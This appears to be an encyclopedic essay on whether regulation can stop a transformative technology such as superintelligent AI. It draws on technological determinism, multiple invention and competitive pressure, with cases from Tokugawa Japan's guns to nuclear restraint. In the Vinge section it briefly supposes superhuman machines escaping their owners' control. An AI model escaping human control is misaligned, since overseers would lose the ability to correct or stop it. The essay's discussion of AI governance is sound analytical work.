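# Can Regulation Stop a Transformative Technology Once It Has Been Invented?

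## What it means to stop a technology

Governments, and sometimes professions or companies, regulate technology by controlling what people may research, build, sell and use. Most regulation is meant to make technologies safer. A small part is meant to prevent a technology altogether, and scholars have long disagreed about whether that can work when the technology could bring great wealth or power. In 2026 the disagreement is mostly about artificial intelligence.

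In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, was arriving. He also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that its arrival is inevitable. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). Earlier that month, a Townhall opinion column, *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026), had raised the familiar objection that a slowdown in the United States would not stop developers in China or elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, thought it might have been better never to develop the technology, but TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* (2026) also quotes him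 as saying "my gut is that we're still in control".

Stopping a technology means different things to these people. A ban, unlike a pause, has no end date. Hinton regrets a technology that already exists, whereas Ansari's ban concerns one that does not exist yet.

The word "invented" is equally loose. It can refer to an idea with some calculations behind it, a laboratory demonstration, a working prototype or a product in millions of hands. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about uranium, which *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Zachary, 2026) calls the mother of all warnings about a new technology. The atomic bomb was then an inference from recent physics, and six years later it was a weapon. With AI, people often conflate two cases. Language models are already in wide use, so a rule about them has to limit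 or reverse that use. A rule against superintelligence would have to prevent something nobody has built, although many of the methods and machines that might produce it already exist.

### Stages and results

A rule can apply at any of five stages. Research establishes whether a technology is possible, and development turns the finding into something that works. Deployment puts it into service, in a market, a hospital or an army. Proliferation spreads it to new holders. Use is what the holders do with it, which is a separate stage because a state may keep a weapon for decades and never fire it. A government that fails at one stage may still succeed at a later one, for example by blocking the deployment of a technology whose research it could not stop.

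Early rules prevent more, but they have to reach work that is often small, cheap and hard to recognise, and they give up benefits nobody can yet measure. Late rules have a more visible target but face better-organised opposition. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained part of the difficulty of acting late through what scholars call technological momentum. Once people have built a system, the money and expertise they have put into it make changing course expensive. For example, American cities that spread out to suit the car are hard to make walkable again.

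Restraint generally means a decision not to research, build, deploy or spread a technology that someone had reason to want. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas defines it more narrowly, as a decision to withhold *indefinitely* from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. The wider sense is more useful because many such decisions held only for a time, and people disagree partly about how long.

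Some technologies are never built, such as the 10-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have had about 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Others are delayed. According to Maas, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A technology can also remain limited to a few holders. Few states have nuclear weapons because most of the roughly 31 to 38 weapons programmes that states undertook or considered were abandoned.

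Another possible result is that a different design prevails. Ahmed (2014) describes how the recumbent bicycle, which the rider pedals while leaning back, became marginal after a racing ban, while people kept cycling on upright bicycles. People also sometimes abandon a technology they have already used, as when treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era.

Regulation was responsible for only some of this. Belief in a law that did not exist delayed the sawmills. Maas's other cases include nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of cost as well as worries about risk, and French hovertrains, which were abandoned because of conflicts of interest within the state elite. A sceptic can say that most such projects were going to fail anyway. Maas replies that observers accept this explanation too readily. They assume that the technology was never viable and that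 governments would have raced to develop it if it had been, when in some cases officials were worried about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Maas claims only "a few" such cases.

It is harder to say how common restraint has been. In a forum comment, Maas mentioned a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed investigation. The true number may be higher, since projects that nobody builds leave few records. But even a complete list would not give a success rate without a list of the technologies that governments tried and failed to restrain. A second version of Maas's essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, comes with the caveat that the analysis does not show restraint to be easy, or wise, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match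 people at most intellectual work.

### The tools

A ban forbids an activity outright and penalises those who do it. Licensing allows the activity only for those who meet certain conditions, and strict enough conditions amount to a ban. A moratorium halts the work for a set time or until some condition is met, which postpones the argument about what should happen afterwards.

Governments can also withdraw funding, which works best where the state is the main funder. DARPA, the American defence research agency, did this in the early 1990s when it cut short a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Liability law discourages a technology without forbidding it by making developers pay for the harm they cause. *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece on AI, argues that the weakness of this approach is that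 nobody can pay for a catastrophe after the fact. Export controls keep materials, machines or know-how from foreign buyers, so they mainly limit proliferation. In a treaty, states promise one another to hold back, and each then needs a way to verify that the others are keeping the promise.

A government can withdraw money from a technology through a budget decision. To enforce a ban, it needs inspectors who know what to look for, and to make a treaty, it needs the consent of rivals.

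### One country or the whole world

A national rule succeeds if the activity stops within the country, while a worldwide halt succeeds only if everyone able to build the technology refrains. The worldwide test is far harder to meet, and for many technologies it is the wrong one. If a product mainly harms the people who live or work near it, a country that bans it protects its own citizens whatever its neighbours do. But if a technology gives its owners power over other countries, or if an accident with it would cross borders, a country that bans it gives up the benefits and still faces much of the danger.

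Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns did well on the first test. As Dafoe recounts, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms, and the policy lasted roughly 200 years, until American steamships arrived with cannon in 1853. The policy did not slow the improvement of guns elsewhere.

The objection in Townhall concerns the worldwide test, since American rules could work well in America while leaving Chinese developers entirely free. The objection is serious if the rules are meant to keep superintelligence from existing anywhere, but much weaker if they are meant to protect American users from faulty products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had the worldwide goal in mind when he called for a global slowdown in a September 2026 essay, which Common Dreams describes.

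Maas sets out why pessimists doubt that a technology can be stopped globally. They argue that a state or company will not hold back alone, because the technology offers too great an advantage, and that several will not hold back together, because a global ban on a fast-moving technology with both civilian and military uses is hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce. However, a worldwide halt requires cooperation only from the governments whose territory holds the people and equipment to do the work, and for some technologies there are few such governments.

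### An older dispute

Philosophers and historians were arguing about whether people control technology long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic, or shapes society, largely regardless of what people choose. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote that *la technique*, the totality of rational and efficient methods in every field of life, had become autonomous. Mumford (1964) argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* that authority in modern societies had passed from visible rulers to the technical system itself. He thought the system trapped its own managers, while everyone else accepted it as "a magnificent bribe" of food, transport, medicine and entertainment. Winner (1977) gathered such ideas under one label in *Autonomous Technology* and quoted the philosopher Martin Heidegger's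 view that technological advance "can never be stopped". It is a little unfair to read all of these writers as claiming that the outcome is inevitable. Mumford called his essay a warning about what may happen, not a prediction. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* finds a message of freedom and hope in Ellul's wider work. Winner thought the idea of autonomous technology was bizarre on its surface, but wanted to know what truth there was in it.

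The social constructivists, a later generation, complained that "technology" in this sense was an abstraction, and that anyone who looked closely at how a machine came about would find only people making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* similarly notes that philosophers who come to the subject from the humanities tend to treat technology as a "black box". Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, set out to open it. They took a principle from the sociology of science, that one should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, and applied it to machines. On this view, saying that a design won because it worked is not enough to explain its success.

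Their best-known case is the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, many different machines had an equal claim to that name, according to Rosen's (1993) summary of the method in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*. The analyst first shows that people understood the artefact in different ways, then looks for the social process by which one version came to count as "the bicycle", and finally relates that process to the wider culture. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists among the groups that mattered for the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Because the anti-cyclists lost, the case is good evidence that people choose among designs but poor evidence that they can reject a technology altogether.

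Dafoe came to think that constructivists and technological determinists were looking at different things. Scholars find more choice and accident the closer they are to daily events, and reach more deterministic conclusions the wider their historical view. Dafoe compares the constructivists to scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves, and who laugh at a colleague for noticing that the water rises with the Moon. The colleague has found a real pattern but can't explain what causes it. Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition causes the pattern determinists see in history.

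If that is right, the quarrel over regulation is partly about scale. Asking whether one country can delay a technology for thirty years means looking at particular laws and officials, while asking whether a world of rival states can do without it permanently means looking at long-run patterns. The long-run view has its own bias. Histories of civilisation mostly cover technologies that people built and mention the unbuilt ones that Maas collects only briefly, if at all, which tends to make what happened look inevitable.

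Constructivism became the dominant view among specialists but persuaded few other people. Zachary complains that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as an out-of-control force to which society can only adapt.

### Three positions

People who argue about whether regulation can stop AI, or any technology of comparable value, hold one of three positions.

Some people think that nobody can stop a transformative technology, and that rules make little difference even to when it arrives. They have two main arguments. The first is that several people tend to come up with the same invention at about the same time, so holding one of them back changes little. The second is that competition forces everyone to adopt whatever gives a rival an advantage.

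Others think regulation can do more. In their view, it can change when a technology arrives, which design prevails and sometimes how many actors have it, but someone will eventually have it.

The most ambitious position is that governments can prevent a technology from being built if enough of them act together. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants them to prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable and proposes a way to prevent it.

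A long delay caused by regulation would be evidence against the first position but not against the other two. Supporting the third requires a technology that people wanted and could have built, but went without for some reason other than having a good substitute, meaning another technology that did roughly the same job at a similar cost. Even with a perfect example, a sceptic could still say that the technology will come eventually, and no finite record can refute that. The third position can therefore be tested only as a claim about a stated period. Fifty years without a dangerous technology may still be worth a great deal to the people who live through them.

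## The argument that inventions arrive whatever anyone decides

Most inventions combine earlier ones. Nobody could build an aeroplane until there were light engines, or a jet engine until there were better compressors and steels that could stand the heat. Once such parts exist, many people can try to build the machine.

People who believe inventions are inevitable argue that once the last prerequisite of a technology exists, anyone who has the training and can get the materials could invent it. Some of those people will try, out of curiosity or to make money. If a government stops one of them, another will finish the work a little later. They conclude that the government can change only who invents the technology and when.

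The argument holds only if people have a reason to try, which is usually profit. Crawford (2022), writing about why some inventions took so long, treats a market as a second requirement for an invention, besides technical possibility. Barbed wire, for instance, was probably of little use until farmers wanted to enclose very large areas of grazing land. Where a market exists, patents strengthen the incentive by giving most of the reward to whoever is first.

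Curiosity can also drive a technology forward, even without a market. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, gave the classic account of this motive in 1954, at a hearing on his security clearance. In 1949 he had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. He testified that the design was clumsy then, but that by 1951 physicists had one so elegant that no technical objections remained. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he told the board, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. His testimony is a candid description of how scientists talk themselves out of their doubts. But curiosity did not decide whether work on the bomb went ahead, because President Truman had ordered it to continue in January 1950, a year before anyone had the elegant design.

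### The Mechanize essay

The strongest modern statement of the argument comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. They give the recent example of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for such a model had existed only since about 2020.

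The United States nearly gave up on nuclear power, and nobody clones people. Barnett and colleagues raise both of these obvious objections themselves, and their whole argument depends on how they answer the first. They write that governments can easily hold back a technology when people have a substitute that works about as well and costs nearly as little. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. They say the real test is a technology with unique and irreplaceable capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many states built despite international efforts to limit them. Their claim is therefore weaker than their title suggests. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, but they allow that governments may delay such a technology or regulate its use.

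Supporters of this argument cite three more cases. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, an effort that collapsed within five years. These failures are weak evidence that inventions arrive whatever anyone decides, because in each case the technology already existed and governments were trying to control its use or spread.

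The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectured that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, then "all important basic capabilities ...". The conjecture covers capabilities, such as flight, without specifying which machine will provide them or when. It would not apply to a civilisation that collapsed or gave up research altogether, but it rules out one that continues doing research and permanently forgoes an important capability. Bostrom recognised that such a civilisation would prove him wrong.

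### How often people invent the same thing

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone at the United States patent office. According to Barnett and colleagues, the office recorded Bell's application fifth that day and Gray's notice of a nearly identical design thirty-ninth. Kevin Kelly writes in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that Gray arrived three hours before Bell, and that at least three other tinkerers had made working telephones years earlier. A decade later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to make aluminium without knowing of each other. They dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passed a current through it, as smelters still do.

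The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton, also a sociologist, had found 261 by 1961. Brian Potter (2025) recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that Merton also noticed scholars had repeatedly discovered this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century. Merton thought that multiples were normal and that single discoveries needed explaining. Part of the reasoning, which Kelly spells out, is that researchers tend to drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it, so most near-duplicates leave no trace.

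A list of coincidences cannot show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count them. Structural biologists usually deposit their protein models in a shared database before they publish, which makes duplicated work visible. More than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins. From 1998 to 2014, the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents from the period.

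Those studies cover every idea, however, and most ideas are minor. Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a list on Wikipedia and looked for independent rivals. For 105 of them, someone else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For 72, or 38%, more than one person had succeeded or come close. Some of this rests on judgement, since it is often unclear who knew about whom. Potter did not count Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, for example, because Hancock had started from a sample of Charles Goodyear's. The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He writes that two or more independent teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from laboratory accidents. Potter's count does not support "almost all", but it does suggest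 that the inventor of something important usually has independent rivals.

Clancy turns rates like these into odds. If *p* is the chance that somebody else makes a given discovery in any one year, the chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a typical idea *p* is perhaps 2 to 3%, so if its discoverer gave up, there would be a 54 to 67% chance that the world would still lack it twenty years later. Important ideas attract more people. Clancy supposes, without measuring it, that *p* is 10% for those, which lowers the chance to 12%. On this reckoning, important discoveries will probably be made even if their first discoverer gives up, while minor ones depend much more on luck. A transformative technology counts as important here, at least if people can see in advance that it will matter.

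A more direct test is the gap between when an invention becomes possible and when somebody makes it. In an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, Potter reports asking Claude, an AI model, to estimate this gap for 166 major inventions. For 64%, the earliest plausible date was no more than fifty years before the real one. For 18%, the average estimated gap was over a century, and for eight inventions it was over a thousand years. It seems people could have used the safety pin much earlier, had anyone thought of it. The hourglass also came late. A writer in Asterisk notes that glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338.

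The gaps were smaller for more recent inventions, though. Claude's estimate of when an invention became straightforward to make was within fifty years of the actual date for all 60 inventions made after 1900, and within ten years for three-quarters of them. These are one model's guesses, and the sample is biased towards determinism because it leaves out anything that became possible but was never invented. Even so, the trend suggests that modern societies don't overlook many profitable ideas for long.

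### Societies that took other paths

Hall and Héroult could read much the same chemistry. Inventors may arrive at the same inventions because they share a scientific culture, in which case societies with no contact should develop differently. Barnett and colleagues respond by citing the Aztecs, who had been separate from Europe for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519. The Spanish found that the Aztecs also had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, currency, a bureaucracy and a professional army.

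Kelly tried to measure this kind of convergence. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia). Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical sequences. The correlation was 0.85 when they included the Americas. The result is striking, but it is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Kelly acknowledges that some of the order is unavoidable, because nobody can make an axe before mastering blades. The catalogue also contains only things that all three regions invented, so it cannot be used to count the things that one region invented and the others never did.

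Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, collects cases of that missing kind. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The determinist's usual answer is that they had no animals to pull a cart, so Crawford's second gate stayed shut. Drago thinks this is wrong, since people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded them with packs instead. But the example also partly supports the determinist, because Mesoamericans did invent the wheel without help from Eurasia, even though they never deployed it.

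Drago's other cases are techniques that people lost. The Greeks built a geared computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. A determinist can answer that both capabilities came back in better forms. A more damaging reply for anyone interested in regulation is that nobody decided to give them up. These cases show that accident plays a large part in how technology develops, but that may not make its development any easier to control than if it were fixed.

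Maas, whose cases of restraint appeared earlier, has also collected examples of premodern societies that took surprising paths, such as Cahokia in North America, which had a complex hierarchy but no writing. In *No True Scotland*, part of a 2026 series, Maas anticipates the objection that such places were not real technological civilisations. If "civilisation" means a society with stone monuments, roads and a standing army, then all civilisations have them by definition. A better objection is that only the paths leading to the Industrial Revolution matter. Maas answers that scholars still disagree about whether coal, printing, population or something else caused it, so nobody can say which earlier choices mattered, and that most farming states never industrialised either.

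These cases are easy to overrate. Maas quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought technical change followed a more regular path once capitalism put every producer under the same economic pressure. The shrinking gaps in Potter's data fit that view.

Modern science still offers some evidence of divergence. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation during the Cold War, and Clancy cites the American Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems. In a longer essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy concludes that policy can probably change the timing, order and details of technologies substantially, but the major ones will tend to appear eventually.

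### The trouble with "eventually"

Drago makes the familiar objection that no historical record can refute the claim that a technology will "eventually" arrive, and also accuses Barnett and colleagues of narrowing their claim. They begin by saying that technologies in general emerge almost as soon as they can, but end by saying this only of technologies that confer a decisive advantage. The argument is circular if the only sign that a technology confers a decisive advantage is that somebody built it.

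Determinists can best reply by specifying, before they look at the record, how large the advantage must be, how soon it must come and what would count as a substitute. Human cloning shows why these terms matter. Barnett and colleagues call it an apparently genuine counterexample, but argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that nobody now alive is likely to see their theory tested on cloning.

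In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist takes up the image of the stream and observes that much of the world's water is not in the ocean. Some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live as they do, despite every modern incentive to change.

The supply of substitutes can also change. Drago's example is renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors paid to develop it. Creating a substitute can therefore move a technology from the class that Barnett and colleagues think uncontrollable to the class they think governments can restrain. Drago hopes that AI that assists workers could become such a substitute for AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues doubt it, because a tool still needs a person to use it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. A substitute for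 superintelligence is even harder to think of, because the appeal of superintelligence is that it would do what nothing else can.

### One inventor and every inventor

Simultaneous invention shows that no particular inventor is necessary, but it doesn't show that a rule binding all inventors would fail. If Congress had banned telephones in 1875, the ban would have covered both Bell and Gray. Instead, they worked under a law that promised a monopoly to whoever invented the telephone, and they competed for it at the same patent office. Their race is evidence of what happens when the law encourages everyone to invent.

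In Clancy's formula, removing one inventor leaves *p* roughly unchanged, whereas an effective general rule lowers it. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban cut the yearly chance of an invention from 10% to 1%. The chance of going twenty years without the invention would rise from 12% to 82%, and the chance of going a century without it would be 37%. Any yearly chance above zero, if it never falls, makes the invention nearly certain eventually, but a ban could still prevent it for several generations.

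A rule also does not need to reach everyone who has the idea. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may think of a possibility at the same time, but that fewer than one in ten of them imagines how to do it, and that the number falls by a similar proportion at each later stage until, usually, one version catches on. These figures are a rule of thumb, but they suggest that regulators would do better to watch the few people who can build a working device than the many who can imagine one. Kelly's account of nuclear research in the Second World War suggests the same. Six teams, working in secrecy from one another, found the formula for the critical mass of a chain reaction. Four treated it only as theory, two used it in experiments, and one built a bomb.

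The determinist can accept all this and still deny that any rule will bind everyone. Kulveit replies that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent, when humanity could get better at acting together. But a ban in one country increases the reward for inventors in other countries, and a government that expects its rivals to go ahead has a reason to let its own inventors continue. The determinist needs an argument about competition to explain why governments would refuse a common rule, because neither curiosity nor the number of capable inventors explains it.

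## The argument that competition forces everyone to adopt

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe made the academic case that fear of rivals keeps governments from holding back. He explained it less formally in his February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Critics of determinism often say that a technology only opens a door and never forces anyone to do anything. Dafoe agrees that it opens a door but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

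### How a choice becomes a necessity

When a technology is new, any group can ignore it. Then one group finds a use for it that makes them richer or stronger in war. With the extra resources, that group can undersell its neighbours, outbid them or conquer them. The neighbours must either adopt the technology or gradually lose land, customers and people to the group that has it. In the end nearly every surviving group uses it, whether or not anybody wanted that result. This process, called competitive selection, resembles natural selection, except that the losers can save themselves by copying the winners.

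Farming may be the largest example. Dafoe mentions evidence that the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell after the agricultural revolution, yet farming spread over most of the world. The usual explanation is that farmers could feed many more people from the same land, so they came to outnumber foragers and pushed them aside. If that is right, competition favours whatever helps a group compete, even when it leaves the group's members worse off. Proof that a technology harms its users would then not be enough to stop it spreading.

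Dafoe describes several levels of selection. Two people can decide to build something, but if they want it to be everywhere, they need money and must overcome anyone who objects, so they face economic competition. Military competition constrains whole societies, since even a long peace with the neighbours usually ends. Dafoe puts the environment above both, because a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust the land it lives on. Culture and individual psychology are at the bottom. Selection at the higher levels is rare, but it overrides the choices people make below them. This helps to explain why scholars who study daily decisions find so much freedom, since a close study covers only a few years and wars are common only over several centuries.

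Most groups act before a rival has beaten them. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation, who observed that engineers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than build one aeroplane after another to see which crash. Similarly, a government can imagine losing a war or a market and adopt the technology before that happens.

This addition makes the theory more realistic, since many states have modernised their armies without first losing a war, but it also makes the theory harder to test. When a government buys a weapon out of fear of a rival, a historian can just as well attribute the purchase to militarism or an ideology of national greatness, a difficulty Dafoe acknowledges. Governments can also misjudge the threat and adopt a technology to keep up with a rival that is not pursuing it.

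Economic pressure can force a country to adopt a technology even without a threat of invasion. Dafoe takes an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited the country's taste for local democracy, but replaced them with a national grid when they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had already authorised a national grid in 1926, so the pressure must have been at least partly economic.

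How quickly competition forces a society to adopt a technology depends on the size of the advantage it gives. Suppose the first adopters hold 1% of the world's resources, and the ratio of their resources to everyone else's grows by a fraction *s* each year. That ratio starts at 1 to 99, so they will own half of the world's resources after *n* years, where (1 + *s*)ⁿ = 99. With an advantage of 2% a year, that takes about 230 years. With 10% it takes 48 years, and with 50% it takes 11. The figures are invented, and real rivals would copy the technology long before the end. Even so, a society can hold out for generations if its rivals' advantage is modest, but may have only a few years if it is enormous.

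### Vinge on machine intelligence

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied this reasoning to AI long before Dafoe did. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge then asked whether anyone could avoid this.

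Vernor Vinge argued that progress toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge's argument combines two claims. The first is that a country that bans machine intelligence by itself will let others develop it first. This follows from competition if the technology is as useful as Vinge thought. The second is that a ban would fail even if every government feared the technology and wanted to stop it. This is true only if some person or company could develop it outside the control of every government, which depends on how much money, equipment and skill the work takes, not on competition. Vinge also assumes that whoever develops it first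 will benefit. Someone who expected superhuman machines to escape their owners' control would have much less reason to race to build them.

Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, but he thought people could influence what it would be like. "We are the initiators", he wrote. He compared the coming change to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and thought people were free to set the initial conditions so that events would go less badly.

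### Two centuries in Japan

Dafoe wanted to test the mechanism on a society that had deliberately resisted the pressure, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868.

In 1543, during a long civil war, Portuguese traders showed matchlock muskets to the lord of Tanegashima island. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, he immediately bought two and told a swordsmith to copy them. Within about two years, smiths in several towns were making them. By the time Japan invaded Korea in 1592, about 30% of its soldiers belonged to firearms units. The Tokugawa then won the civil war and restricted the making and owning of weapons. They expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and, from 1641, confined the few remaining European traders, who were Dutch, to Nagasaki.

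In Dafoe's story, the shogunate paid gunsmiths not to work, and Japan ended up forgetting the technology. The story became famous through *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised the book as arguing that the Japanese turned their backs on guns for more than 200 years after 1637, and called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The book appealed to people who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons.

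Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's claim that Japan gave up the gun. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence for readers of English. Villagers owned large numbers of guns throughout the Tokugawa period. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number rose to 586 by 1836. In 1687, farmers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. The evidence also fits poorly with Perrin's date. After a large uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

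Much of the confusion comes from an edict of 1588, before the Tokugawa took power, which ordered farmers to surrender swords, bows, spears and guns. Enomoto explains that officials mostly used it to stop farmers from wearing swords in public, because the rulers wanted to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Under the Tokugawa, farmers used guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. The rulers did suppress private violence. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used bows, spears or guns in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and villagers also came to an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. When farmers brought guns to a protest, they usually fired them as signals.

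The story about the gunsmiths is partly true. Galindo García (2026) recounts in *Tools and regalia* that guns in this period ceased to be mainly weapons of war and became farm tools for commoners and symbols of rank for warriors. In 1607 the shogunate made the town of Nagahama the only authorised centre of production. It later paid the smiths there a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not sell guns secretly to earn a living. But production continued, including outside Nagahama. The town of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, although the number of gunsmiths there fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715. Between 150,000 and 200,000 guns were probably in circulation during the period.

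The Japanese therefore kept their guns and the knowledge of how to make them, but they largely stopped improving them. They knew of flintlocks, which were replacing matchlocks in Europe, from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. The shogunate restrained production and development far more than use. This was a smaller achievement than Perrin described, but it is still remarkable that a major weapon barely changed for two centuries.

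The corrected history fits Dafoe's mechanism better than the myth does. While the warlords were fighting one another, they adopted guns within a few years. Once one of them had won, the other lords had no wars that required better guns, and the shogun had good reason to keep them from getting any. Serious work on improving guns resumed only when foreigners became a threat.

Japan could no longer ignore that threat after 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with orders to open the country to trade. His steamships could move against the wind, and he demonstrated what their cannon could do to the shore. He said he would return in a year for an answer, with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, in which a new government took power in the emperor's name and set out to modernise the country. It sent people abroad to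 gather books on every branch of industry. By the Second World War, Japan was strong enough to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

Isolation probably did more than gun laws to weaken Japan by 1853. The country lacked steamships and the industry to build them, neither of which existed anywhere when the shogunate closed the borders in the 1630s.

Japan is also an example of vicarious selection failing. Several Japanese writers saw the danger decades in advance. One argued in 1825 that adopting foreign weapons was the only way to resist foreign influence, and another reported in 1842 that the coastal defences of Edo, now Tokyo, were poor. The shogunate had known about better weapons for two hundred years, but by its last decades it was too weak to pay for rearmament, and it feared that lords who rearmed would become too strong to control. Competitive pressure can take a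 long time to have an effect partly because a government may foresee what competition will require it to do and still be unable to do it.

### Guilds and laboratories

Competition between towns should work similarly, except that the losing town gives up customers rather than territory. Economists often explain the timing of industrialisation by the size of markets, since a costly machine pays for itself only if its owner can sell enough. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2020), in *Spatial competition, innovation and institutions*, also consider the people who stood to lose. Craft guilds, which controlled skilled trades within a town, had good reason to resist machines that saved labour, but they had no power over other towns. Customers had to keep paying for handwork if the next town was far away, but if it was close and had the machine, they could buy there, and the guild's members would lose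 their income anyway.

In this model, industrialisation depends on how strongly the guilds' jurisdictions compete with one another, not just on market size. To test the idea, Desmet and colleagues assembled historical evidence on guilds and innovation and calibrated the model to England and China. It reproduces the order in which the two countries industrialised and the gap of nearly two centuries between them. This is modest support, because England and China differed in many other ways, and a model with adjustable parameters can often be made to fit two dates. The model is still useful for thinking about regulation, because it predicts that resistance to a technology should last longer where the resisting authority covers a larger area or has more distant competitors.

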